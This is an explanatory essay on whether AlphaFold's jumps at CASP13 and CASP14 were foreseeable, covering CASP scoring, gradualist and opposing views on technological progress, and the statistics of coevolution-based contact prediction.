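# Whether AlphaFold's jump could have been foreseen from coevolution and deep contact prediction

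## Protein structure prediction, the CASP contest and the two AlphaFold results

Protein structure prediction tries to compute a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Researchers had worked on the problem for nearly fifty years when DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, entered the field's main blind contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), in 2018. Its system, AlphaFold 1, won the hardest category that year. In 2020 a redesigned system, AlphaFold 2, came close to experimental accuracy on most targets. Both systems drew on academic work from the preceding decade, especially on coevolution (the tendency of two positions in a protein family to change together, which suggests that they touch) and on the deep neural networks that academic groups had begun to apply to it. Judging how much of this a close follower of the field could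 have foreseen in 2016 or 2017 first requires knowing how CASP scores predictions and what the two systems achieved.

### Sequence, structure and the cost of an experiment

Each amino acid in a protein chain is called a residue, and the order of the residues is called the sequence. Every residue contributes a few atoms to a repeating backbone, including one called the alpha carbon. A side chain branches off the alpha carbon and gives the residue its chemical character. The first atom of the side chain is the beta carbon, which only glycine, the smallest amino acid, lacks. Most chains fold into a compact shape in the cell, and a protein's function depends largely on that shape. Long chains often fold into several compact units, called domains, which CASP usually scores separately.

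The biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in 1972 that a protein's sequence should fully determine its structure, according to *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of its second result. If so, structure can in principle be predicted from sequence. But it is not possible to try every shape, because a typical protein has about 10^300 possible conformations, as Cyrus Levinthal estimated in 1969.

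The alternative to prediction is to determine a structure experimentally, using X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) or cryo-electron microscopy. One structure can take years of trial and error on equipment that costs millions of dollars. Sequences are far easier to obtain. By late 2020, according to DeepMind, the main public databases held about 180 million protein sequences and about 170,000 structures, or roughly one structure for every thousand sequences. This imbalance explains the demand for prediction and the appeal of coevolution analysis, which extracts structural information from sequences.

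### How CASP works

John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP in 1994, and it has run every two years since. Its targets come from experimental groups that are about to solve a structure, or have solved one and not yet released it. *Target highlights in CASP13* reports that 36 such groups offered 75 proteins and complexes for the 2018 contest. The organisers dropped eight because the structure did not arrive in time or because relevant information came out early.

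Participants receive only the sequences. Automatic servers must return a model within 72 hours, while other groups have three weeks. Each group may submit up to five models per target. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), the organisers' overview of CASP13, describes the procedure as double-blind, meaning that the predictors cannot see the structures and the assessors do not know who made which model.

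This matters for measuring progress, because a group that tests a method on published structures can tune it, knowingly or not, until it does well on them. CASP prevents this by using structures that are not yet public. Its targets change each time, however, so better results in one contest might only reflect easier targets. The organisers check for this, and found very little difference in the average difficulty of the hardest category across CASP11, CASP12 and CASP13. The contests also don't generally overstate how well methods perform, because a newly solved structure picked at random is on average easier to predict than most CASP targets, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*.

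CASP sorts its targets by how much known structures can help predict them. In template-based modelling, a sequence search finds a relative of known structure, which a modeller can use as a template and adjust for the differences. This works because proteins with similar sequences usually have similar shapes. In free modelling, the search finds no template. *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, by the CASP13 assessors Abriata and Dal Peraro, reports 32 free-modelling targets and 13 borderline ones.

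A free-modelling target has no detectable template, but it may have hundreds or thousands of relatives whose sequences are known and whose structures are not. Predictors line up these sequences position by position, and coevolution methods work on the resulting multiple sequence alignment. The target's fold may not be new either, since the databank can contain a similar fold whose sequence doesn't resemble the target's. Free modelling in CASP is therefore much easier than prediction from one sequence alone, and how much easier depends on how many different relatives biologists have sequenced.

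### GDT_TS

CASP's main score for a model is GDT_TS, the total score of the "global distance test". A program lays the model over the experimental structure and finds the percentage of residues whose alpha carbons lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and an atom is one or two ångströms wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages, which *Blind Assessment of Monomeric AlphaFold2 Protein Structure Models with Experimental NMR Data* writes as

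GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If a model of a 200-residue protein places 60 residues within 1 Å of their correct positions, 100 within 2 Å, 140 within 4 Å and 180 within 8 Å, the percentages are 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the score is their average, 60. A residue within 1 Å counts in all four percentages, and one more than 8 Å away counts in none, however far off it is.

That last property is why the score is used for rough models. Suppose a model places 90% of its residues within 1 Å and misplaces the other 10%, a loose tail, by 20 Å. Its GDT_TS is 90, but its root-mean-square deviation, a more traditional measure that squares each error before averaging, is more than 6 Å, which would suggest that the whole model is poor.

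A random model gets a GDT_TS score between 20 and 30, Kryshtafovych and colleagues note, and above about 50 the overall topology, the path of the chain through space, is usually correct. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who competed at CASP13, puts accurate topology at around 70 in the blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Above 90 the small details are generally right too, including side chains, although GDT_TS does not measure side chains directly. Moult's informal threshold for a model that can compete with experiment is also about 90.

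The significance of a 20-point gain therefore depends on the starting score. A rise from 30 to 50 turns a useless model into one with a recognisable fold, while a rise from 70 to 90 adds the detail that a drug designer might need. A score of 100 is not a realistic target, because experimental structures also contain errors. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the overview of CASP16, reports that single-protein accuracy rose slightly from 2020 to 2022 and hardly at all in 2024. This suggests that the practical ceiling is close to what AlphaFold 2 reached.

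### Contacts and L/5 precision

Much of the progress before 2018 came in the more modest task of predicting which residues touch. *The whole is greater than its parts* gives CASP's definition of a contact as two residues whose beta carbons are less than 8 Å apart, with the alpha carbon used for glycine, which has no beta carbon. A contact map for a protein of length L is an L × L table with a 1 where two residues touch and a 0 where they do not.

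Residues close together in the chain are often close in space whatever the fold, so predicting contacts between them reveals little. Long-range contacts, between residues at least 24 positions apart, are more informative because they show which distant stretches of the chain come together. If residues 20 and 95 touch, for example, the chain between them must double back. A few dozen such contacts can rule out most of the possible folds.

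Assessors usually score contact predictions by L/5 precision, where L is the number of residues in the protein. A method ranks all long-range residue pairs by their predicted likelihood of contact, and the assessors check only the top L/5. For a protein of 150 residues, they check the top 30 pairs. If 21 of the 30 are real contacts, the precision is 70%.

The same protein has 8,001 pairs of residues at least 24 positions apart, so the measure covers a very small part of the map. It doesn't penalize a method for the contacts it misses, so a precision of 70% does not mean that the method has found 70% of the contacts. Scores can also reach the maximum, after which the measure can't show further improvement. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the best predictions for ten free-modelling targets at CASP13 were already 100% correct by this measure.

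### What the two systems achieved

At CASP13, AlphaFold 1 placed first in free modelling, and Yang Zhang's group, a long-established competitor, placed first in template-based modelling (AlQuraishi, 2019, *AlphaFold at CASP13*). The size of AlphaFold 1's lead drew more attention than the ranking. In an earlier version of that letter, the blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi compared the results with the average gain per contest from CASP10 to CASP12. The runner-up had improved by almost exactly that average, and AlphaFold 1 was ahead of the runner-up by about the same amount again. AlQuraishi warned against relying on this comparison because the average comes from only three contests.

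AlphaFold 1 led mostly because it got more folds right. Senior (2020), DeepMind's paper on the system, shows it ahead particularly between 0.6 and 0.7 on the TM-score, a measure of overall shape that runs from 0 to 1. It had the best model on only about a third of the targets. The rest of the field had also improved. The average GDT_TS of the best free-modelling submission for each target, from any group, rose from 52.9 at CASP12 to 65.7 at CASP13, according to CASP's website.

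AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 by a much larger margin than the first AlphaFold had won CASP13. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over all targets. Counting the best of five submissions, 87 of 92 domains scored above 70 and 58 scored above 90. The assessors rank groups by summed z-scores, which measure how far a model is above the average submission for its target. AlphaFold 2's total was 244.0, and the next group's was 90.8. According to the CASP14 overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), another group had a higher GDT_TS than AlphaFold 2 on only four targets.

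AlphaFold 2's median score in free modelling alone was 87.0. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that, on the hardest targets, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 where the second-best models stayed below 60.

These figures are easy to mix up, and any forecast looks better or worse depending on which of them it has to match.

| GDT_TS | Contest | Targets | Whose models | Statistic |
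|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.9 | CASP12 | Free modelling | Best from any group | Mean |
| 65.7 | CASP13 | Free modelling | Best from any group | Mean |
| 87.0 | CASP14 | Free modelling | AlphaFold 2 | Median |
| 88.0 | CASP14 | All | AlphaFold 2, first-ranked models | Mean |
| 92.4 | CASP14 | All | AlphaFold 2 | Median |

The rise from 65.7 to 92.4 is 27 points in two years, but the second number includes the easy targets. Within free modelling the difference is 21 points, though this compares a mean with a median, and the best of all groups with a single system. AlphaFold 1's own free-modelling average must have been below 65.7, so DeepMind's gain on its earlier system was probably larger than 21 points. AlphaFold 2 matched experiment on about two thirds of all targets. In free modelling, 75% of the best models reached 80, but only about 30% passed 90.

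Poor experimental data may explain part of the remaining gap in scores between easy and hard targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the hardest CASP14 targets tended to have the poorest data, and they could not separate the effect of target difficulty from that of data quality. Jumper and colleagues recount that other researchers reanalyzed the NMR data for T1029, a protein with a very low score, and derived a new structure that agreed with AlphaFold 2's model at a GDT_TS of 89.

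The organisers spoke of a solution after both CASP contests, but they meant different things. In 2019 they judged that the new methods had essentially solved the problem of finding the right topology for single proteins, given enough related sequences, but that the models were still far less accurate than X-ray structures. In 2021 they meant that the models rivalled experimental structures in accuracy. A forecaster in 2017 could have correctly predicted the advance in topology and still have been badly wrong about when models would reach experimental accuracy.

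### Timeline, 2011 to 2020

- 2011: Debora Marks and colleagues predict contacts from coevolution in real protein families and use them to fold the chains.
- 2012–2013: David Jones's group and then Hetunandan Kamisetty and colleagues publish further statistical methods of this kind, which AlQuraishi counts among the first to work on real proteins.
- 2014: CASP11. The best L/5 precision in free modelling is 27%, after many years at around 20%. For the first time a group builds a good model of a large protein with a new fold, 256 residues long.
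- 2016: CASP12. The best precision reaches 47%, and 26 methods beat the best one of 2014.
- 2017: Jinbo Xu's group publishes its deep residual network for contact prediction, an early version of which it had tried at CASP12.
- Autumn 2018: Xu posts a preprint on predicting distances between residues in place of yes-or-no contacts, a few weeks before the CASP13 results.
- December 2018: CASP13. The best contact precision reaches 70%, and AlphaFold 1 wins free modelling.
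- January 2020: DeepMind's full paper on AlphaFold 1 appears in *Nature*.
- 30 November 2020: DeepMind announces AlphaFold 2's results at CASP14. The best contact precision has barely changed since 2018.

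## Three answers to whether the jump was foreseeable

Calling AlphaFold "foreseeable" can mean four things. A forecaster in 2017 might have predicted the direction, that deep networks fed with coevolution data would produce better models of proteins without templates. Predicting the size of the advance is harder, because the forecaster would have to name the accuracy those models would reach. Predicting the date means naming the CASP at which they would reach it, and predicting who would do it means choosing between the established academic groups and a newcomer such as DeepMind.

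A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers give probabilities for future events, put a 90% chance on DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, or one of its subsidiaries winning at CASP15 in 2022 (*Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction*, 2021). None of them won, because DeepMind did not enter. Metaculus forecasters had done better on the direction of progress. From early 2019, they gave a chance of more than 80% that a breakthrough in structure prediction would come before 2031. But that deadline was twelve years away, and the breakthrough of 2020 probably came sooner than most of them expected.

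Most of the disagreement over whether AlphaFold's jump was foreseeable is about predicting both its size and its date. In 2017 it was safe to say that computers would one day predict protein structures accurately, since a whole field was working towards it. Predicting near-experimental accuracy by 2020 would have been far bolder. The date of the forecast also matters, because everyone at CASP in December 2018 knew that DeepMind was competing and how well it had done, which a reader of the 2017 papers didn't know.

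### The gradualist case that the jump was foreseeable

By 2017 the main ideas behind AlphaFold 1 were in print. Researchers had shown that coevolution reveals contacts and that enough correct contacts determine a fold. Contact precision had risen sharply at CASP11 and CASP12, and Jinbo Xu's group had published a deep network that improved on earlier contact predictors. Someone who knew this could have reasoned that better contacts would produce more correct folds and raise free-modelling scores. CASP's 2020 press release describes AlphaFold 2 as "building on the work of hundreds of researchers across the globe".

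So far this supports only a forecast of direction. Predicting the size and date of the jump also requires a rule about how fast technologies improve. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has developed such a rule most fully. According to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he took over the "gradualist" position from the economist Robin Hanson and set it out in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. The post is about whether the effects of AI in general on the world will arrive smoothly or all at once.

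Christiano argues that large jumps are rare where many people work on a problem and care about the result. Competing groups soon find the easy improvements, leaving a long series of small ones, none of which puts a group far ahead. A new approach can still replace an old one, but it usually starts out worse and takes years to catch up, so observers can watch it improve and estimate when it will overtake the old one. Trend lines should therefore be a good guide to future progress in a crowded field.

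Structure prediction looks like a favourable case for this rule because many groups competed in a public contest every two years, were judged by an agreed score, and usually published their methods after each round. If the rule holds there, a forecaster who extended the trends of 2014 and 2016 should have come close to the results of 2018 and 2020.

The case that AlphaFold was foreseeable borrows Christiano's general rule, but he never endorsed this use of it. In a written exchange in September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI who thinks that abrupt jumps are common, offered AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to gradualism. Christiano replied that he did not know what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people had been working on the problem, and guessed that its value was fairly small. He applied an economic test, under which he would be surprised if a given amount of research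 spending produced something worth far more than it cost. That test leaves open whether anyone could have predicted the scores at CASP14.

Christiano's discussion of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, is a better guide to how he might have approached proteins. From 1980 to 2015, Go programs had improved by about one stone of handicap a year, mostly through the work of individual programmers or small teams. He argued that we should expect a jump when a large laboratory takes on a problem that has received little effort, and that the size of the jump should follow roughly from the increase in effort. Even so, his best guess was that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend.

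By this reasoning, forecasting the size of the jump in protein structure prediction required forecasting who would enter the field. A large, well-funded team joining a field of small academic groups should produce a jump, but in 2017 an outsider had little reason to expect such a team to join. AlQuraishi recalls in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that DeepMind's entry in 2018 surprised him and many others.

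The rule also depends on how the field is defined. Critics of Christiano gave the example of the Wright brothers. Many people were working on flight, if balloons and airships count, but few were working on heavier-than-air machines. Similarly, many groups were working on structure prediction in 2017, but few of them were large teams of full-time machine-learning engineers. A gradualist who defines the field after seeing the result can explain any jump, so the definition has to be fixed beforehand.

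### AlQuraishi's view that only the first AlphaFold was foreseeable

AlQuraishi thinks AlphaFold 1 stayed within "the usual expectations of academic progress", although it got there faster, but he calls AlphaFold 2 a "seismic" shift. His opinion carries weight because he worked on the problem and had published a forecast between the two contests.

AlQuraishi explained the difference by comparing it to computer vision. In 2012 a deep network beat conventional methods on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and the field soon switched to deep learning. Some people called AlphaFold 2 the "ImageNet moment" of protein structure prediction, but he thought that label belonged, if anywhere, to the contact-prediction work Xu's group first released in 2016. He likened AlphaFold 2 to reaching 2020's ImageNet accuracy in 2012. On this view, someone following the field closely could see in 2016 that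 deep learning had arrived, but not how far it would go in four years.

AlQuraishi explains the failure of his own forecast by distinguishing engineering problems from scientific ones. In an engineering problem, competent specialists know what is needed and are mainly uncertain about how much time and money it will take. In a scientific problem, nobody knows how to reach a solution, so it might take a year, a decade or a century. He thinks structure prediction was a scientific problem until AlphaFold 2 showed that a solution existed. He had believed he understood the problem well, and he might even have said that such accuracy required physics-based methods, such as simulating how a protein's atoms move. In some ways the problem turned out to be easier than the field had thought.

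If he is right, nobody in 2017 knew how much accuracy a network could extract from sequences and known structures, and nobody could have found out by surveying other groups' published methods.

This view is weakest on AlphaFold 1. By AlQuraishi's own 2018 estimate, described above, AlphaFold 1 improved on the previous contest by about twice as much as the field usually did, so it is generous to say the result fit "usual expectations". *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes a "discrete shift" already at CASP13. It also cites a 2024 study by Cavalli of academic laboratories working on protein prediction, which found that those run by life scientists hired more computer scientists after AlphaFold 1 appeared. This suggests that some groups had not foreseen the 2018 result and changed their expectations because of it.

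### Yudkowsky's view that precedents are not forecasts

Yudkowsky accepts that AlphaFold 2 had precursors, including AlphaFold 1. He argues that every invention has them, so someone can always look back and find that it was not unprecedented. He denies that these precursors would have helped anyone predict the result.

Yudkowsky's main argument is that having most of the ideas does not give most of the performance. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes, for example, were not working aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo added few new ideas to what AI researchers already knew, yet it broke the trend in Go. According to Yudkowsky, the pieces of AlphaFold 2 also had precedents scattered across AI, but he thought only DeepMind could combine them into something so complicated without an example to follow. He therefore rejected the idea that another group should have had a system 90% as good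 shortly beforehand.

The CASP14 results support his last point, since the second-best models were far behind on the hardest targets. Such a gap was unusual for the contest. The leading groups, especially those of David Baker and Yang Zhang, had often finished close together, and AlQuraishi names AlphaFold 1 as the only real exception in recent memory.

AlQuraishi's own work is further evidence, because it had not led him to expect AlphaFold 2's result. In 2018 he had published a model that could be trained as a single unit, from sequence to finished structure, and he then spent two years on networks that work directly on atoms in three dimensions. When DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, he recognised what he took to be versions of both ideas.

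Yudkowsky also argued that a small technical difference can carry a technology past a threshold of usefulness. He thought that AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing experiments and that AlphaFold 1 was not. Later data support the idea that AlphaFold 2 passed a threshold of usefulness, but not that it replaced experiments. Hill and Stein found no noticeable drop in new experimental structures up to early 2024. Structural biologists instead used the predictions as starting models for their experiments. Basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown increased by 15 to 40% relative to proteins whose structure was already known.

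Yudkowsky's view faces two objections. The first is that he did not predict AlphaFold 2 either; neither he nor Christiano had a forecast of AlphaFold on record. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had caught people like Christiano off guard, without stating his own expectations in advance. The second is that a theory that allows large jumps almost anywhere will fit any jump that occurs, so the fit is weak evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky made the same demand of gradualists, arguing that they should publish forecasts too because being unsurprised afterwards is not enough.

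The other objection is to Yudkowsky's inference that, because only DeepMind combined the pieces, only DeepMind could have. AlQuraishi writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that if the research had taken ten years instead of four, the ideas would probably have matured slowly and several laboratories would have published them. If he is right, DeepMind changed the date of the advance much more than its content.

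The three views give different answers to the four claims, and they disagree most about size and date.

| Claim | Gradualist case | AlQuraishi | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Foreseeable from published work | Foreseeable | Visible mainly in hindsight |
| Size | Foreseeable from trends | Foreseeable for AlphaFold 1, not for AlphaFold 2 | Not foreseeable |
| Date | Foreseeable to within a few years | AlphaFold 1 somewhat early, AlphaFold 2 many years early | Not foreseeable |
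| Who | Unimportant, since rivals should be close behind | DeepMind's entry was a surprise | Decisive, since few could combine the parts |

### What the experts' surprise proves

Researchers who saw the CASP14 results first-hand were surprised. Lupas and fellow CASP14 assessors write that they witnessed "an astonishing breakthrough". AlQuraishi had never expected to see a scientific advance so rapid. He first suspected the targets might have been easy that year, but the organisers had measured their difficulty and found them harder than in the previous few contests. Hill and Stein quote a later account in which conference attendees described themselves as "in shock".

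Some economists base research designs on this surprise. Hill and Stein compare proteins that already had an experimental structure with proteins that had none, before and after July 2021, when DeepMind released its first large set of predictions. The proteins without a structure gained much more structural information than the others, so Hill and Stein can attribute a difference in later research to AlphaFold 2. If laboratories had expected the predictions, they might have changed their projects before the release, which would have blurred the before-and-after comparison. Hill and Stein also cite a 2026 study by Yu, which uses AlphaFold 2 as an unexpected shock to study scientists' careers.

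However, the method requires only that few laboratories changed course before the structures became available in July 2021, almost eight months after the news from CASP14. It does not require AlphaFold 2 to have been unpredictable. Hill and Stein distinguish between two of the four claims, writing that the community may have expected DeepMind to win in 2020 but did not expect so much progress.

Experts' surprise is weak evidence that nobody could have known. Many of those surprised were structural biologists who determine structures by experiment and had no reason to follow L/5 precision. Others had watched prediction improve slowly for decades and may have given that history too much weight. Even specialists seldom write down what they expect, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether they misjudged the evidence or never considered it.

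A written forecast from someone who followed the field closely is better evidence, and AlQuraishi's is the clearest example. In December 2018, after seeing the CASP13 results, he forecast only when models would get the topology right, and AlphaFold 2 surpassed that level two years before the date he gave. He later recalled that he had expected experimental accuracy to take much longer, but he had not put that in writing. A reader of the 2017 papers had less evidence and would probably have done no better by the same reasoning. But we can't conclude from one forecast that the evidence supported no better one. That depends on what the published results implied about future accuracy, regardless of what readers concluded from them.

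### What precedents prove

The opposite mistake is to treat a list of precedents as proof that a forecast was possible. People who trace AlphaFold 2 back to its sources find only the ideas that led to it. A researcher in 2017 saw those ideas among many others, most of which led to nothing comparable. Suppose the literature held twenty promising ideas and the eventual system needed four. A forecaster would have had to favour the right combination out of 4,845, or at least expect some combination to work very well.

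Some of the precedents also looked weak when they appeared. AlQuraishi's single-unit model and a similar one by John Ingraham and colleagues did not perform as well as methods based on multiple sequence alignments. In hindsight they look like early signs of AlphaFold 2, but at the time their results gave observers good reason to doubt the approach.

Hindsight can even change what people think a forecaster predicted. After CASP14, some Twitter users quoted AlQuraishi's 2018 post as proof that he had predicted the result. He answered in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that he "most certainly had not". He had correctly foreseen that predicted structures would improve, but these readers also credited him with foreseeing how much and when.

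The choice of measure leaves similar room for error. Yudkowsky suspected gradualists of searching past data for a measure on which a jump looks smooth, but their critics could just as easily search for one on which it looks abrupt. In structure prediction, the best contact precision barely changed between 2018 and 2020, while the accuracy of the best structures rose sharply. Someone who followed only the contact scores would have thought the field had stopped improving. A fair test therefore has to use the measures people were already following in 2017 and count the promising ideas that failed as well as those that succeeded.

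### Where the three views part

The three views make different predictions about what the record should show on six points.

- The signal in coevolution: the gradualist case needs published work to have shown by 2017 that alignments held much more structural information than existing methods were extracting, including for proteins with few known relatives.
- The deep networks: the gain from residual networks in 2016 and 2017 could have been a single step up or the start of a steep climb. A forecast of size depends on whether anyone could tell which.
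- The step from contacts to structures: if more accurate contacts had not reliably produced better models at CASP11 and CASP12, even the direction of progress was less certain than it now appears.
- The trend lines: gradualists expect an extrapolation from earlier contests to come close in both 2018 and 2020. AlQuraishi's view implies that it comes close only in 2018, and Yudkowsky's gives no reason to trust it in either year.
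- The design of AlphaFold 1: if academic groups were about to take the same steps, as Xu's work on distances suggests, DeepMind mainly brought the result forward. If they lacked the people or resources to do so, Yudkowsky's argument applies to 2018 as well.
- The design of AlphaFold 2: the more its accuracy came from improving contact and distance prediction, the stronger the gradualist case. AlQuraishi and Yudkowsky both expect most of the gain to have come from elsewhere.

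## How much structure could be read from coevolution by 2017

By January 2017, academic groups had spent eight years using a new kind of statistical analysis to infer contacts from multiple sequence alignments, and had modelled hundreds of protein families with no solved structure. To predict further progress, a forecaster needed to know how the analysis worked, how many sequences it required and how fast biologists were collecting them.

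### Why touching residues change together

The members of a protein family descend from a common ancestor and usually keep its shape while their sequences drift apart. Natural selection limits this drift. If one of two touching residues mutates, the contact may weaken and the protein may work less well. A mutation at the other position can then restore the fit. These paired changes accumulate over evolution, so the amino acid at one position helps predict the amino acid at the other.

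Weigt, White and colleagues (2009), in *Identification of direct residue contacts in protein-protein interaction by message passing*, describe two positions that are in contact in two related bacterial signalling proteins, even though the amino acids at both positions differ. Proteins in this family bind in pairs. In MicA, a glutamate at position 86 forms a hydrogen bond with a serine at position 106. In PhoP, a tryptophan at position 86 stacks against a histidine at position 106.

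To find such pairs, a researcher counts how often each amino acid appears at each position of the alignment, and how often each combination appears at each pair of positions. A standard measure of association is the mutual information

MI(i,j) = Σ f_ij(a,b) ln [ f_ij(a,b) / (f_i(a) f_j(b)) ]

Here f_i(a) is the share of sequences with symbol a at position i, and f_ij(a,b) is the share with a at position i and b at position j. The sum covers all pairs of the 21 symbols, which are the 20 amino acids and a gap. The sum is zero if the two positions vary independently, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if half the sequences have glutamate at i and serine at j while the other half have tryptophan at i and histidine at j.

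### Why plain correlation failed for two decades

The idea of predicting contacts from coevolution was more than 20 years old by CASP12. Yet methods that used it did not significantly improve the poor results of contact prediction at any contest up to CASP10 in 2012, according to *Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12* (Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues, 2018).

Positions can vary together for several reasons other than contact. Closely related species share amino acids at many positions because they inherited them from a recent ancestor. Two distant residues may both help to bind another molecule. In a small alignment, some positions will vary together by chance.

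The most damaging problem was indirect correlation. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also tend to change together, even if they are far apart. In a simple chain where A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C is 0.81. That may be higher than the correlation between two residues that touch elsewhere in the protein, and ranking pairs by correlation would then put the false contact above the real one.

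More sequences do not solve this problem, because they only make the estimate of the misleading correlation more precise. A forecaster who extrapolated the growth of sequence databases in the 1990s would therefore have expected progress too early. Progress required both the right statistics and enough sequences. AlQuraishi traces the statistical solution to a 1999 paper by Alan Lapedes and colleagues, who could test it only in simulation because large enough protein families were not yet available.

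### Separating direct from indirect links

The solution, direct coupling analysis, fits a single statistical model to the whole alignment instead of scoring each pair of positions separately. It infers a set of direct links that together account for all the observed correlations, including the indirect ones.

A chain of three positions shows how this works. Suppose that position 1 touches position 2, position 2 touches position 3, and positions 1 and 3 do not touch. To keep the example simple, let each position hold a number, such as an electric charge, instead of an amino acid. The correlation is 0.5 for each touching pair and 0.25 for positions 1 and 3. The table of correlations, C, and its matrix inverse, C⁻¹, are:

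```
           C                          C⁻¹
 1.00   0.50   0.25         1.33   −0.67    0.00
 0.50   1.00   0.50        −0.67    1.67   −0.67
 0.25   0.50   1.00         0.00   −0.67    1.33
```

In C, the entry for positions 1 and 3 is 0.25, which looks like a weak contact. Inverting the matrix removes this indirect link, so the same entry in C⁻¹ is zero, while the entries for the two real contacts are nonzero.

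The reason is that each off-diagonal entry of the inverse reflects the association between two positions after allowing for all the others. Rescaling the entry and reversing its sign gives the partial correlation. With three positions, Stein, Marks and Sander (2015), in *Inferring Pairwise Interactions from Biological Data Using Maximum-Entropy Probability Models*, write it as

r13·2 = (r13 − r12 r23) / √[(1 − r12²)(1 − r23²)]

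The product r12 r23 is the correlation that the chain alone would produce between positions 1 and 3. Here it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the observed correlation, so the partial correlation is zero. If the observed correlation were 0.40, the partial correlation would be (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, and the two positions would probably be directly linked.

### The Potts model and two ways to fit it

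Real positions hold one of 21 symbols instead of a number, so researchers use a model from statistical physics called the Potts model. It gives every possible sequence A1 … AL a probability of belonging to the family:

P(A1, …, AL) = (1/Z) exp [ Σ h_i(A_i) + Σ e_ij(A_i, A_j) ]

The first sum has a single-site term h_i(a) for each position, which is high if position i favours amino acid a regardless of the rest of the protein. The second sum has a term e_ij(a,b), called a coupling, for each pair of positions. It is high if a at position i and b at position j occur together more often than expected from the rest of the model. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

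The model has to reproduce the frequencies in the alignment, both for single positions and for pairs. Many models could do this, so researchers choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the data allow and so adds no assumptions beyond what the data require. The formula above gives this model.

Estimating h and e is difficult. For a protein of 150 residues, the model covers 11,175 pairs of positions and has nearly 4.5 million independent parameters. Computing Z exactly would require adding up a term for each of 21^150 possible sequences, a number with 199 digits. Weigt and colleagues approximated the calculation with an algorithm called message passing, but it took about four days for 60 positions and would have taken more than a month for 100. Two faster methods made the analysis practical.

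**Inverse covariance.** This method extends the three-position example. It replaces each position with 20 yes-or-no columns, one for each symbol except the last, which the others determine. For every pair of columns it computes the covariance

C_ij(a,b) = f_ij(a,b) − f_i(a) f_j(b)

and then takes the couplings from the inverse of the whole table:

e_ij(a,b) ≈ −(C⁻¹)_ij(a,b)

For a protein of 150 residues, the table has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, which a computer can invert quickly. The result is approximate because the method treats yes-or-no data as if they followed a bell curve. Researchers add small artificial counts because combinations that never occur in the alignment could otherwise make the inversion impossible. PSICOV, a program from David Jones's group, adds a penalty that pushes weak entries of the inverse to zero. This suits proteins because each residue touches only a few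 others.

**Pseudolikelihood.** The second method avoids Z by predicting one position at a time from all the others. The probability of finding amino acid a at position r, given the rest of the sequence, is

P(a at r | the rest) = exp [ h_r(a) + Σ e_rj(a, A_j) ] / Σ_b exp [ h_r(b) + Σ e_rj(b, A_j) ]

The denominator now has 21 terms, one for each symbol b that could occupy position r. A program adjusts h and e to make the observed amino acids as probable as possible across all positions and sequences, with a penalty on large values. Stein and colleagues report that this method performed better than plain inversion. GREMLIN, a program from David Baker's laboratory, uses the same method and can also include prior information about which pairs are likely to touch.

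Both methods produce a table of couplings for each pair of positions, and programs then reduce each table to a single score. Some use the overall size of the couplings. Weigt and colleagues introduced "direct information", the mutual information that two positions would have if only their direct coupling linked them. The pairs with the highest scores become the predicted contacts.

### What the founding tests found

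Weigt and colleagues tested the idea on contacts between a bacterial sensor protein, which detects a signal, and the regulator protein that responds to it. Bacteria carry about ten such pairs on average, so some 300 genomes yielded 2,546 protein pairs. Mutual information identified 32 strongly correlated pairs of positions. Nine of these also had high direct information, while 22 did not, and their correlation appeared to come from many weak links.

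The researchers then checked the predictions against an experimental structure of two related proteins bound together, in which they could measure 408 pairs of positions. The ten pairs with the highest direct information were all within 6 Å of each other. When they ranked the same pairs by mutual information, the second pair was wrong, and the share of correct pairs soon fell to between 30% and 40%. Both rankings used the same sequences, so the improvement came entirely from the statistical method.

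The same analysis also worked within a single protein. Among the regulators alone, the 23 highest-ranked contacts were correct and the 24th was false. Weigt and colleagues suggested that such predictions could help compute structures from sequences, but they did not try it.

In 2011, Faruck Morcos and colleagues made the method fast enough for wide use by replacing message passing with matrix inversion. They tested it on 131 protein domain families. For most of these, the predicted contacts reproduced the overall pattern of the true contact map, which made it less likely that the signalling proteins had been a lucky choice.

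Later that year, Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011), in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, turned predicted contacts into complete structures without using templates or fragments of known structures. They used the strongest couplings to limit the distances between residues, generated three-dimensional shapes that met those limits, and refined the shapes with a physical simulation. Most earlier successes at predicting a fold without a template were on proteins of fewer than 80 residues, but the 15 proteins in this test had between 48 and 258.

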